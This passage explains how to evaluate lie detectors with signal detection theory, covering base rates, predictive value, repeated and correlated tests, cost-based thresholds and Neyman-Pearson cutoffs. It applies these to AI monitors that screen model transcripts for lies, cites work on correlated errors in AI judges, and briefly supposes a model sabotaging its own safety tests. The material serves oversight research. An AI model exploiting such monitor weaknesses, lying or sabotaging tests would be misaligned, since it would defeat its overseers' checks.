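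| 1 in 10 | 4.9 | 0.63 | 1.9 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 100 | 54 | 7.0 | 21 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 545 | 70 | 208 | 20 |

Replacing a poor test (AUC 0.60) with a good one (0.90) cuts the index, the number of false alarms per liar caught, to about an eighth. Moving the good test's threshold so that it catches 20% of liars instead of 80% cuts the index to about a tenth. Testing a population in which half the people are liars, instead of one in 1,000, cuts it to a thousandth. The Council warns against taking the exact values literally, since real scores may not follow the model, but expects their orders of magnitude to hold for any credible ROC curve.

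The difference follows from the odds formula. The odds before the test can fall without limit as liars become rarer, but the likelihood ratio stays within a fairly narrow range for any test of ordinary quality with a useful hit rate. In theory, a user could raise the threshold until half the alarms were right, even with one spy in 1,000. At that threshold, under the equal-variance model, a test with an AUC of 0.90 would catch about one spy in 250. To catch 80% of spies with half the alarms right, a test would need a false-alarm rate of 0.08% and an AUC of about 0.998.

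Success in criminal investigations is therefore poor evidence that a test is suitable for screening. The National Research Council gives the example of a test with an AUC of 0.80 that catches half of liars. An alarm from this test is 81% likely to be right for a suspect who had an even chance of being guilty before the test, but only 0.4% likely to be right for an employee from a group with one spy in 1,000.

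Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, but each alarm is as likely to be false as before unless the people tested are more likely to be lying than the rest. An agency that tests only staff with access to its most sensitive files has chosen them for the damage they could do, and they may be no more likely to be lying than anyone else.

### Putting limits on an unknown base rate

Nobody knows the base rate in a real screening population, but evaluators can often narrow it down enough to reach a decision. The National Research Council reasoned from known cases, such as the one major spy the FBI had caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Even if the true number were ten times higher, the rate would be only one in 10,000, and the Council concluded that the rate of major security threats in the security agencies was almost certainly far below 1%. For a test with an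 AUC of 0.90 that catches 80% of spies, a base rate of 1% means 21 false alarms for each correct one, and a base rate of one in 10,000 means about 2,000. Nearly every employee the test flags is innocent at either rate, even though the two rates differ a hundredfold. The base rate would be far higher if minor infractions counted as well as spying.

Counting alarms does not help much in telling whether there are any spies. With a false-alarm rate of 16%, a test on 10,000 employees produces about 1,600 alarms if there are no spies and about 1,606 if there are ten. The count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 37. Any small error in the assumed false-alarm rate also changes the expected count.

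Reading a random sample is more reliable where someone can establish the truth about each case. If a careful reader checks n randomly chosen cases and finds no lies, the 95% upper limit on the base rate of lying is about 3 ÷ n. The limit is one in 1,000 after 3,000 honest transcripts and one in 10,000 after 30,000. If the reader would recognise only half of the lies, these limits double.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates. The paper considers a defence that stops 90% of attempted deceptions and interferes with 0.1% of harmless interactions. Among 100,000 interactions with 100 attacks, it stops 90 attacks and interferes with about 100 harmless interactions, so 47% of its interventions are justified. That precision rises to 90% if one interaction in 100 is an attack, and falls to 8% if one in 10,000 is. The AUC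 would be the same in all three cases. The paper also suggests running checks only at high-value points, such as before a large transfer, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic.

### One million AI transcripts

Suppose a company runs a lie detector on one million transcripts of its AI model's conversations, and the model lies in 100 of them. The detector catches 80% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Under the equal-variance model, these rates imply an AUC of 0.988. The company then tightens the threshold until the false-alarm rate is 0.01%. The right-hand column shows a much better detector that catches 80% of lies at this lower false-alarm rate.

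| | 1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms, same detector | 0.01% false alarms, better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.9994 |
| Lies caught | 80 | 29 | 80 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 100 | 100 |
| PPV | 0.8% | 22% | 44% |
| False positive index | 125 | 3.4 | 1.25 |

At five minutes per transcript, reading every alarm in the left-hand column would take 840 hours. Reading the 129 alarms in the middle column would take about 11 hours but leave 71 of the 100 lies unread. An evaluator who quoted the 80% hit rate with the 0.01% false-alarm rate would be describing the detector in the right-hand column, which the company doesn't have.

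Alarms with a PPV of 0.8% can still be useful. A flagged transcript is about 79 times as likely to contain a lie as one picked at random, and finding 80 lies by random reading would take about 800,000 transcripts. A low PPV means an alarm isn't enough to conclude that a transcript contains a lie, but it can be acceptable if alarms are only used to choose which transcripts a person reads.

This problem is easy to miss in most tests of AI lie detectors because the tests contain many lies. A detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a PPV of 95% when half of the transcripts are lies, but less than 2% when one in 1,000 is. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) examined how rarity affects AI judges that look for "hidden intentions", such as covert advertising or false claims of expertise. They built a set of model responses, half of which contained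 such behaviour, and made it obvious so that detection would be as easy as possible. They concluded that auditors would either face many false alarms or miss rare cases unless false-alarm rates were vanishingly small, and that larger models and reasoning models did not remove the problem. Many hidden intentions are not lies, and the harmless responses came from scripted set-ups, so the error rates may not carry over to lie detection, but rarity lowers a lie detector's PPV in the same way.

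### What a pass tells you

For a pass, the corresponding formula is

odds of a lie after a pass = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − H) ÷ (1 − F)]

In the National Research Council's screening example, 8,394 employees pass at the 80% setting, and two of them are spies. A pass lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,200. At the 20% setting, 9,959 pass and eight are spies, so the chance falls only to about one in 1,250. The negative predictive value, which is the share of passes that are right, is 99.98% at the 80% setting and 99.92% at the 20% setting. Both values are high mainly because 99.90% of the employees are innocent.

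A pass at the strict threshold is weak evidence of honesty in any population. A suspect with an even chance of guilt is still 45% likely to be guilty after passing at the 20% setting, compared with 19% at the 80% setting. In the company's transcripts, a pass at the 1% false-alarm rate lowers the chance of a lie from one in 10,000 to about one in 49,500. After the company tightens the threshold, a pass lowers it only to about one in 14,000.

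The share of people who fail gives a rough idea of how little a pass means, because with rare liars almost all alarms are false and the alarm rate is nearly equal to F. The National Research Council calculated the hit rates this implies:

| AUC | Hit rate if 3% fail | Hit rate if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 48% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.70 | 14% | 7% |

A programme that passes 99% of the people it tests therefore misses most of the spies among them, even if the test is good. But the Council found that polygraph and counterintelligence officials widely believed that passing "clears" a person of suspicion. It warned that this confidence could lead agencies to relax their other precautions, which would make them easier to spy on than if they had never run the test.

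### Testing again

Repeated testing can still miss a spy. The Council thought that if Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years, had taken three polygraph tests during that time, he would probably have passed them all unless the test had an AUC as high as 0.90. The hit rates in the right-hand column above lead to the same conclusion. A spy's chance of passing three independent tests is 0.87³, or 66%, with an AUC of 0.80, and 0.70³, or 34%, with an AUC of 0.90. Even if Hanssen had failed a test, many innocent colleagues would have failed too.

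Repeated tests can instead reduce false alarms. In serial testing, only people who fail one test take the next, and a person counts as deceptive only after failing them all. Doctors do this when they follow a mammogram with a biopsy. The National Research Council explains that if the tests are independent, their hit rates multiply and so do their false-alarm rates. "Independent" here means that an innocent person who fails one test is no more likely than other innocent people to fail the next, and that a liar who passes one is no more likely than other liars to pass the next. Applying the 80% setting repeatedly to the 10,000 employees gives:

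| Tests failed | Spies | Innocent employees | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 256 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 41 | 11% |

Three independent tests given in sequence catch about half of the spies with 41 false alarms, while a single test with its threshold set to catch half produces 340. The people each test flags are a smaller group with a higher base rate of spies, so an alarm on the next test is more credible. But a spy who passes the first test is not tested again, so the hit rate of the whole sequence can't exceed that of the first test.

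An agency can also give everyone both tests and act if either raises an alarm. If the tests are independent, their miss rates multiply, and so do their correct-rejection rates. Two such tests at the 80% setting would catch 96% of spies and accuse 29% of innocent employees. Averaging the two scores before applying a threshold uses the evidence better than either rule. If the threshold is set to catch 64% of spies, as the two serial tests do, averaging produces about half as many false alarms as the serial tests.

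### Errors that happen twice

All these gains depend on the tests making independent errors, which is unlikely when the same person takes the same test again. Someone who is terrified of a false accusation will probably react strongly both times. Having several examiners score one chart separately can average out their individual mistakes, but the chart still records that person's fear. If the examiners see one another's scores, they will agree more often, and the Council points out that this can make the result less accurate while making it look more reliable. The Council knew of no test more accurate than the polygraph that could serve as the next stage of screening, so that stage would have to be a detailed investigation.

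A simple model shows how much shared error costs. Suppose an evaluator averages n tests with equal discriminability, and a share r of the error variance is common to all of them. Then

d′ of the average = d′ of one test × √[n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)]

An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a d′ of 1.81. Averaging two independent tests raises this to 2.56. If the tests share half of their error variance, averaging two gives 2.09 and averaging ten gives 2.44. Adding more such tests cannot raise d′ above 2.56, the value for two independent tests.

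The expression under the square root is the effective number of independent tests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) calculates the same quantity for AI judges that chose the better of two responses, which is a different task from detecting lies. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

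For two-stage testing, the correlation between judges' errors matters more than their overall accuracy. If two judges each err on 8% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, one judge will be wrong in about 60% of the cases that the other gets wrong. The second judge would therefore fail to correct most of the first judge's mistakes.

Adding a second copy of the same model helps little. When Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a Qwen judge that differed only in their random starting point, the second added just 0.11 to the effective number of judges. Using models from different companies may not help much either, since the leading models' errors were about as strongly correlated across companies as those of three Gemini models were with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations between models from the same developer,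 but also between more accurate models in general. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the leading models' errors were much less correlated with those of small open-weight models, at 0.07 on average. But more independent judges help only if they are also accurate enough. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges on one dataset, from 1.9 to 3.8, yet a majority vote of all 11 was slightly less accurate than a vote of the three leading models named above (91.5% against 93.3%).

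A different type of judge may still have the same weaknesses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper type of judge, on scoring work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and passing cases from one type to the other helped little. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes or disagreements in the human labels, which would make both judges appear wrong when they were correct.

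The company with a million transcripts might send its 10,079 alarms to an AI judge that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary honest transcripts. If the judge's errors were independent of the detector's, 72 lies and about 100 honest transcripts would remain, for a PPV of 42%. But the honest transcripts the detector flagged tend to look like lies, perhaps because the model was playing a dishonest character. If the judge also flags half of these, about 5,000 honest transcripts remain and the PPV is 1.4%. The evaluator has to measure the judge's false-alarm rate on honest transcripts that the detector flagged to find out which figure is closer.

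## Choosing the threshold

The company with a million transcripts could read about 10,000 alarms and find 80 of the 100 lies, or read 129 alarms and find 29. Choosing between these options requires a judgement about how bad a missed lie is compared with a false alarm. Once that judgement is made, the best threshold can be calculated. Swets (1992) pointed out in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* that decision analysis can help find the threshold that suits a given situation and purpose.

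### The rule that minimises cost

Take one case with a known score, and let q be the probability that it is a lie, given that score and the base rate. Flagging it costs (1 − q) × the cost of a false alarm, on average. Passing it costs q × the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

q ÷ (1 − q) > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

The left side is the odds of a lie. As with an alarm, these odds equal the odds before the test, b ÷ (1 − b), multiplied by a likelihood ratio. For an exact score, the likelihood ratio is the height of the lie curve at that score divided by the height of the truth curve. The detector should therefore say "lie" when

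likelihood ratio > [(1 − b) ÷ b] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

The right side is usually written β (beta). Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived the rule in 1954. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000), Swets, Dawes and Monahan recommend it for many kinds of repeated yes-or-no decisions, including finding tumours and judging whether someone is lying.

The cost of a miss or a false alarm is how much worse its outcome is than that of the correct decision. If a missed spy does 500 units of damage and investigating a spy costs 2 units, a miss costs 498 units. If clearing an honest employee has some benefit, the cost of a false alarm is the harm it does plus that lost benefit.

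The same rule gives a point on the ROC curve. Lowering the threshold slightly adds a thin slice of the lie curve to the hits and a thin slice of the truth curve to the false alarms. The ratio of the first slice to the second is the slope of the ROC curve, which equals the likelihood ratio at the threshold. Moving up the curve reduces the total cost as long as the slope is above β, so the best point is where the slope equals β. This version works for any ROC curve that gets steadily flatter towards the right, even if the underlying distributions aren't bell curves. Swets and colleagues note that thresholds used in practice mostly correspond to slopes between 5 and 1/5.

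With equal-variance bell curves, the likelihood ratio at a score x is e^(d′x − d′²/2), where x is measured from the average truth. Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives

threshold = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

The best value of c, measured from the midpoint between the curves at d′/2, is ln(β)/d′. For a given β, the bias should therefore be stronger when d′ is lower. Bond and DePaulo's average judge has a d′ of 0.20. If one statement in ten is a lie and both errors are equally bad, the best c for this judge is 11, which means never saying "lie".

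### Ten liars among 10,000 people

Suppose a test with a d′ of 1.81 (an AUC of 0.90) screens 10,000 people, ten of whom are lying. The odds that any one person is honest are then 999 to 1. The table gives the best threshold for four assumptions about how bad a miss is, with all losses measured in units of one false alarm.

| Cost of a miss | β | Threshold | Liars caught | False alarms | Total cost | Cost of flagging nobody |
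|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 8.2 | 1,824 | 3,650 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.18 | 3.6 | 148 | 790 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.45 | 0.5 | 3 | 98 | 100 |
| 1 | 999 | 4.72 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 9.99 | 10 |

When the two errors are equally serious, the best policy is to flag almost nobody. A programme of this size would raise an alarm about once in 33 rounds of testing. An evaluator who chooses the threshold with the highest percent correct also assumes that the errors are equally serious. Swets and colleagues consider maximising percent correct not very useful because it ignores the balance between the two kinds of correct answer.

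In the top row, the test raises an average of 223 false alarms for each liar caught, although a miss is counted as being as bad as 1,000 false alarms. The average is lower because the 1,000 limit applies to the last liar caught. Acting on the most suspicious scores produces the fewest false alarms per liar caught, and each further reduction in the threshold adds more false alarms per additional liar. Below a threshold of 0.91, catching one more liar would add more than 1,000 false alarms.

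A detector with the wrong threshold can do more harm than no detector. Suppose a miss is as harmful as 100 false alarms, and an agency sets the test to catch 80% of liars. If the test raises 1,598 false alarms and misses two of ten liars, the total harm equals that of 1,798 false alarms. Flagging nobody would miss all ten liars, which is as harmful as 1,000 false alarms. At this threshold, the test raises about 200 false alarms per liar caught, a ratio called the false positive index. The test is therefore better than no test only if a miss is more harmful than about 200 false alarms.

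The estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm doesn't have to be exact, because total harm changes slowly near the best threshold. If a miss is really as harmful as 1,000 false alarms, an agency that assumes 500 or 2,000 causes about 9% more harm than the minimum, and one that assumes 100 causes 80% more. Errors in the base rate have the same effect, since β depends on the product of the two ratios.

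The shape of the curves also matters. Suppose the three invented detectors with the same AUC of 0.90 each screen these 10,000 people, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The detector with widely spread lies (a standard deviation of 2) is expected to catch 5.8 liars with 70 false alarms, compared with 3.6 liars and 148 false alarms for the equal-variance detector. The detector with tightly bunched lies (a standard deviation of 0.5) should flag nobody, because its likelihood ratio never rises above 7.9 and β is 10. Its highest scores are weaker evidence of lying than its moderately high ones, because honest cases reach the extremes more often than lies do.

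### Rules that do not ask for a price

Many organisations can't or won't say how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and use a simpler rule. The next table shows several of these rules applied to the same test and the same 10,000 people. The last column gives the number of false alarms that would have to be as bad as one miss for each threshold to be the best choice.

| Rule | Liars caught | False alarms | Implied cost of a miss |
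|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 8.2 | 1,822 | 999 |
| False-alarm rate capped at 10% | 7.0 | 999 | 506 |
| False-alarm rate capped at 1% | 3.0 | 100 | 76 |
| 50 investigations | 2.2 | 48 | 47 |

Capping the false-alarm rate is known as the Neyman–Pearson rule. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed that, for any cap, flagging the cases with the highest likelihood ratios catches the most lies. Swets and colleagues think the rule is suitable when someone can name a false-alarm rate that is acceptable and say that anything higher is intolerable. The rule gives every honest person the same known limit on the risk of a false accusation, whatever the base rate and however many lies the organisation wants to catch. Setting the threshold also requires only honest cases.

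A cap on one error rate does not limit the other. Scurich, John and Burns (2022), in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, examine this for airports, where a risk score decides which passengers may use a quicker security lane. They suggest fixing the share of riskier passengers who get into that lane, so that nobody has to state explicitly how serious each kind of error is. With a d′ of 1.0 and a limit of 10%, about 60% of low-risk passengers would have to stay in the ordinary queue. With a limit of 1%, 90% would. Raising d′ to 2.0 while keeping the 10% limit would reduce the share to 23%.

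Keeping the same cap everywhere also changes the implied weight of a miss relative to a false alarm from one population to another. A 1% cap implies that missing a liar is as bad as 76 false alarms when one person in 1,000 is lying, and as bad as 760 when one in 10,000 is. When half the people are lying, it implies that one false alarm is as bad as 13 misses.

HIV blood tests show how a threshold chosen for one use can be wrong for another. According to Swets and colleagues, manufacturers chose thresholds for screening donated blood and kept them when clinics began testing people. A false alarm on donated blood wastes a pint, while a false alarm on a person leads to more tests and possibly to trouble with insurers. The number infected per 100,000 ranged from about 30 among low-risk donors to 45,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the harms and benefits of each decision had been the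 same for every group, the best slope would have fallen from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors. The thresholds of three widely used tests had slopes of 0.40, 1.20 and 1.15. The first test caught 95% of infections with a false-alarm rate of 17%, and the second caught 92% with a rate of 5%. The two were about equally accurate, and Swets and colleagues saw no good reason to approve both for the same settings.

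A fixed budget of investigations suits an organisation limited mainly by staff time. It ranks everyone by score and investigates from the top until the budget is used up. No one has to estimate the base rate or set a cutoff in advance, and the workload never exceeds what the staff can handle. Investigating the 50 highest scorers would find about two of the ten liars, whereas investigating 50 people at random would find, on average, one liar in every 20 attempts. The funder can also see how many more liars a larger budget would find. A second 50 investigations would find 0.8 more, and a budget of 500 would find 5.6 in all.

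The weakness of a budget is that it stays the same however many people are guilty. If the programme tests a group with no liars, it still investigates 50 honest people. If it tests 1,000 people instead of 10,000, each honest person is about ten times as likely to be investigated, even though the test and the person are the same. Setting a minimum score for investigation prevents the worst cases, but somebody then has to choose that score.

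The balanced threshold, which makes the two error rates equal, is convenient for comparing detectors. The National Research Council calculates that at an AUC of 0.90 it classifies 81.8% of liars and 81.8% of truthful people correctly. It is a poor default for policy, because it minimizes the expected harm from errors only when β is 1. According to Scurich and colleagues, this requires the ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a false alarm to equal the ratio of truthful people to liars. With one liar in 1,000, equal error rates are right for someone who considers a miss as bad as 999 false alarms, and with one in 10,000, for someone who considers it as bad as 9,999.

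Software often makes this choice without the user noticing, by picking either the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity or the point on the curve nearest the top left corner. On a symmetric curve, both methods give equal miss and false-alarm rates. Scurich and colleagues use the sum in a worked example for security staff, and it gives a cutoff with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 18.3%. They then warn that finding the best threshold also takes careful thought about the costs.

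### Two cutoffs

An organisation that can investigate a case further has three options instead of two, so it needs two cutoffs. Swets and colleagues describe law schools that compute an index from each applicant's grades and test score. The schools presume they will admit applicants above one cutoff and reject those below another, and a committee reads the files in between. Doctors also use two cutoffs for cholesterol, and a reading between them leads to watchful waiting.

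The cutoffs follow from the same reasoning as the single one. Suppose an investigation always finds the truth and costs 1 unit, a wrongful accusation costs 20, and a missed liar also costs 20. Passing someone without investigation is worthwhile only if the chance that they are lying is below 1 in 20. Accusing someone without investigation is worthwhile only if the chance that they are honest is below 1 in 20. For 10,000 suspects, half of them guilty, and the same test, this gives:

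| | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Accused on the test alone | 1,181 | 28 |
| Investigated | 3,791 | 3,791 |
| Passed on the test alone | 28 | 1,181 |

The test settles only about a quarter of the cases, but with few errors. For the employees, suppose that a missed spy costs 1,000 units and the other costs stay the same. The lower cutoff then falls almost exactly at the midpoint between the curves, and 1,822 honest employees and eight spies go on to an investigation. The upper cutoff is more than six standard deviations above the average honest score, so practically no spy would reach it. When liars are this rare, no score from such a test can justify an accusation by itself. In 2002, a commission under the former FBI director William Webster similarly recommended that the bureau take no adverse action against staff solely because of a polygraph result.

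The value of an inconclusive band depends on what happens to the employees in it. If nobody follows up their results and they keep their jobs, only the upper cutoff matters, and the programme's hit rate is much lower than documented. If managers quietly pass them over for promotion, the lower cutoff applies, and the false-alarm rate is far higher.

### A blurred cutoff

All these rules assume that liars don't respond to the threshold, but a spy who knows which scores pass can try to produce one. For this reason, the US Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, uses no hard cutoff when it selects passengers for the quicker lane. Scurich and colleagues report that passengers with lower-risk scores are more likely to be selected, but that even those with the safest score are sometimes refused. An attacker therefore can't count on any particular kind of passenger being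 selected.

Blurring the cutoff makes classification less accurate, because it sometimes flags a less suspicious person and passes a more suspicious one. The effect is the same as adding random noise to the scores. Noise with half the standard deviation of the scores would lower d′ from 1.81 to 1.62 and the AUC from 0.90 to 0.87. It is unknown whether deterrence makes up for that loss. The National Research Council thought that some ambiguity about the threshold would make a polygraph programme a better deterrent, but it found no direct research on whether such programmes deter anyone.

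### The case against pricing the errors

The National Research Council explained the cost-minimising rule but advised against using a quantitative cost–benefit analysis to decide on polygraph screening. It gave two main reasons. The evidence is too weak to estimate many of the quantities the analysis needs, and no scientific method can put some of the costs and benefits on one scale, such as staff morale at the national laboratories and a small increase in the chance of catching a saboteur. Well-informed people disagree about how much such things matter. The Council thought that scientists should set out the likely consequences of each policy and leave those involved in the decision to debate the values.

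Its appendix on decision analysis shows how hard the estimates would be to make. The cost of an undetected spy ranges from almost nothing to an enormous sum. A study of 139 Americans charged with spying between 1940 and 1994 found that many were low-ranking people who needed money and naively tried to sell secrets. Of those caught since 1978, 38% were caught on their first attempt. A single estimate of the cost of a miss has to average these people with the few who betray agents or weapons designs, and it depends mostly on those few.

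Swets and colleagues reply that refusing to state the trade-off doesn't avoid it, because "any threshold implies some cost-benefit structure". An agency that runs a polygraph at a given cutoff has already accepted a certain number of false accusations for each spy caught, and leaving that number unstated only makes it harder to criticise. They grant that being explicit leaves a decision-maker open to attack. They point out that judges in particular avoid it, and that no court has ever said how many safe people a hospital may detain as dangerous to prevent the release of one who turns violent. In their view, such criticism can lead to better decisions, whereas nobody can dispute or correct a decision that rests on intuition.

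Philosophers have a related dispute about whether social values should affect how much evidence scientists require before accepting a claim. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) propose using signal detection theory to work out how far values should move the threshold. They add that this calculation also requires the base rate. Two people with identical values should choose different thresholds if one expects one liar in ten cases and the other expects one in ten thousand.

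The reply shows that no cutoff is free of value judgements. This is consistent with the Council's point that science can't determine how to weigh false accusations against missed spies. The Council's appendix suggests a table that lists, for each policy, the number of people screened, the cost of screening, the spies remaining, the false accusations and the security violations, without combining them into a total. A reader can still compare two policies by dividing the extra false accusations by the extra spies caught and asking whether the exchange is acceptable. The disagreement is over whether a calculated optimum should set the threshold. In screening for spies it probably shouldn't, because the base rate and the damage are each uncertain by at least a factor of ten, and an error that large can nearly double the total cost. The calculation can still rule out thresholds that almost nobody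 would defend.

### Working back from the cutoff to the price

To find the price that a cutoff implies, the evaluator turns the rule round:

cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm = [(1 − b) ÷ b] ÷ likelihood ratio at the threshold

The table does this for the three settings that the National Research Council applied to its suspects and employees, still with an AUC of 0.90.

| Liars caught | Employees, 1 in 1,000 lying | Suspects, 1 in 2 lying |
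|---|---|---|
| 80% | One missed spy is as bad as 890 false alarms | One false alarm is as bad as 1.1 missed culprits |
| 50% | One missed spy is as bad as 190 false alarms | One false alarm is as bad as 5 missed culprits |
| 20% | One missed spy is as bad as 42 false alarms | One false alarm is as bad as 24 missed culprits |

An evaluator who doesn't trust the bell curves can compare two settings directly. Raising the share of spies caught from 50% to 80% means catching three more and accusing another 1,258 innocent employees, or about 420 for each extra spy. Anyone who prefers the 80% setting is willing to accuse at least that many innocent employees to catch one more spy.

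The cutoff implies how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, but that figure is only as reliable as the base rate used to calculate it. If one employee in 10,000 is a spy, the 80% setting implies that a miss is as bad as about 8,900 false alarms, instead of 890. An agency should therefore disclose this figure for a range of base rates. The agency may object that it never weighed the errors this way, and it may well be right. An official who sees the figure can still either accept it or move the cutoff.

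For the company with a million transcripts, a false alarm mainly takes up five minutes of reading, so the value it implicitly places on finding another lie can be measured in reading time. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the company behaves as if finding one more lie were worth 79 hours of reading. At 0.01%, the implied value is less than an hour. Even that may be too high if the lies are about restaurant hours a model made up. If they are about sabotage of the company's own safety tests, a manager who saw that figure would probably loosen the threshold.

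### Who sets the threshold and who bears the errors

The person who sets a threshold rarely bears the consequences of both kinds of error. According to the National Research Council, a false alarm in employee screening distresses the employee, wastes skills that are useful only in that job, and may force the employee to look for a worse one. The government loses an experienced worker and has to train a replacement, and colleagues may become less productive. Missed spies harm the whole country. The Council therefore wants any analysis to take society's viewpoint and include the harm to the person tested.

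Leaving out the harm to wrongly investigated employees can move the threshold a long way. Suppose an agency considers a missed spy as bad as the harm it suffers from 1,000 mistaken investigations, and each mistaken investigation harms the employee nine times as much as the agency. If the agency counts only the harm to itself, it would choose the threshold that gives 1,824 false alarms. If it also counts the harm to the employee, a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, and the best threshold gives 148 false alarms.

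The right threshold also depends on who is being tested. Rejecting an honest applicant usually does less harm than suspending an honest employee, because the applicant has not yet learned the work. The Council adds that rejecting a nuclear physicist harms both sides more than rejecting a baggage screener, because the physicist is harder to replace and would have more trouble finding a similar job. A threshold that flags more people makes sense where false alarms do little harm, or where the job gives access to secrets whose disclosure could do great damage.

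If nobody sets the threshold centrally, the people who operate the test will each set their own. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with electrical currents. Swets and colleagues report that the technicians' false-alarm rates ran from zero to almost 100%. The bases also differed in accuracy, but a range that wide means there was no common threshold. Experts who think about the question disagree too. In a survey of directors of AIDS counselling centres, a quarter would discuss a shorter life expectancy with a patient whose probability of infection was above 15%, and half would wait until it reached 95%. By the rule above, the first group treats failing to warn an infected patient as nearly six times as bad as warning a patient needlessly, while the second treats a needless warning as at least 19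 times as bad as a failure to warn.

Manufacturers are no better placed to choose the threshold, since they don't know who will be tested or how serious each kind of error would be. Swets and colleagues found no published reasons for the thresholds of the HIV tests, and one drug company turned down software that would have let doctors adjust them. Buyers can make matters worse by specifying a high hit rate without limiting false alarms, as purchasers of cockpit warning systems commonly did. Manufacturers met that specification, and the systems gave so many false alarms that officials wondered whether pilots would still react quickly if only one warning in 20 was real.

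The National Research Council concluded that elected officials, or people they appoint, should decide how many false accusations to accept for each spy caught. Those officials need the knowledge of polygraph examiners and agency specialists, but the Council warns in an appendix that specialists tend to keep old policies after conditions have changed, put their clients ahead of society, and place too much faith in their own methods. Evaluators can supply the ROC curve, a range for the base rate, and the trade-off between false accusations and spies caught that each cutoff implies, but this doesn't give them the authority to decide which trade-off to accept.

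## Fixing the cutoff and testing whether it holds on new cases

Once officials have settled on an acceptable false-alarm rate, an evaluator uses the scores of honest cases to find the cutoff that produces it. The evaluator then checks that the cutoff still gives that rate when the people, prompts or models change.

### From a target rate to a score

Suppose the target false-alarm rate is 1% and the evaluator has scores for 1,000 honest cases. Setting the cutoff at the eleventh-highest score leaves ten cases, or 1%, above it. But the highest scores would differ in another 1,000 honest cases, and a cutoff chosen this way has a true false-alarm rate above 1% about 58% of the time. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) demonstrates the same failure in a simulation.

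The solution is to leave fewer than ten cases above the cutoff. If a of n honest cases score above it, then

chance that the true rate exceeds α = sum, for j from 0 to a, of C(n, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j)

where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The right side is the chance of seeing a or fewer alarms if each honest case raises one with probability α. The evaluator picks the lowest cutoff that keeps this chance under a chosen limit, such as 5%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, set out the steps of this procedure, which its inventors call the umbrella algorithm. It uses only the order of the scores, so it works for any detector and doesn't assume a bell curve. The honest cases must be ones that played no part in training the detector.

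The table shows the procedure's results for a 1% limit with 95% confidence. The last column is for an equal-variance detector that would catch 80% of lies at a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%.

| Honest cases | Most that may score above the cutoff | Average true false-alarm rate | Hit rate at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 72% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 0.70% | 76% |
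| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 78% |

With a small sample of honest examples, the evaluator has to set a stricter cutoff to be sure of meeting the false-alarm limit, and so misses more lies. More honest examples therefore raise the hit rate, even though the detector stays the same.

With fewer than 299 cases, even the highest honest score is too low to serve as the cutoff, and *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that no other score in the sample can then qualify. The minimum comes from setting a to 0 in the formula, which leaves (1 − α)^n. *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019) gives the solution, which for 95% confidence is

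n ≥ log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − α)

This comes to 299 honest cases for a limit of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

The same numbers apply when someone else has already fixed the cutoff and the evaluator is only checking it. If the detector raises no alarms in 299 new honest cases, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is at most 1%. With one alarm, that upper limit rises to about 1.6%. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of raising no alarms in 299 honest cases, so an evaluator who wants a good detector to pass needs a larger sample and a test that allows a few alarms.

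These calculations treat every case as independent. If 299 replies come from 30 conversations, and replies in the same conversation tend to get similar scores, the sample provides much less information than 299 independent cases would.

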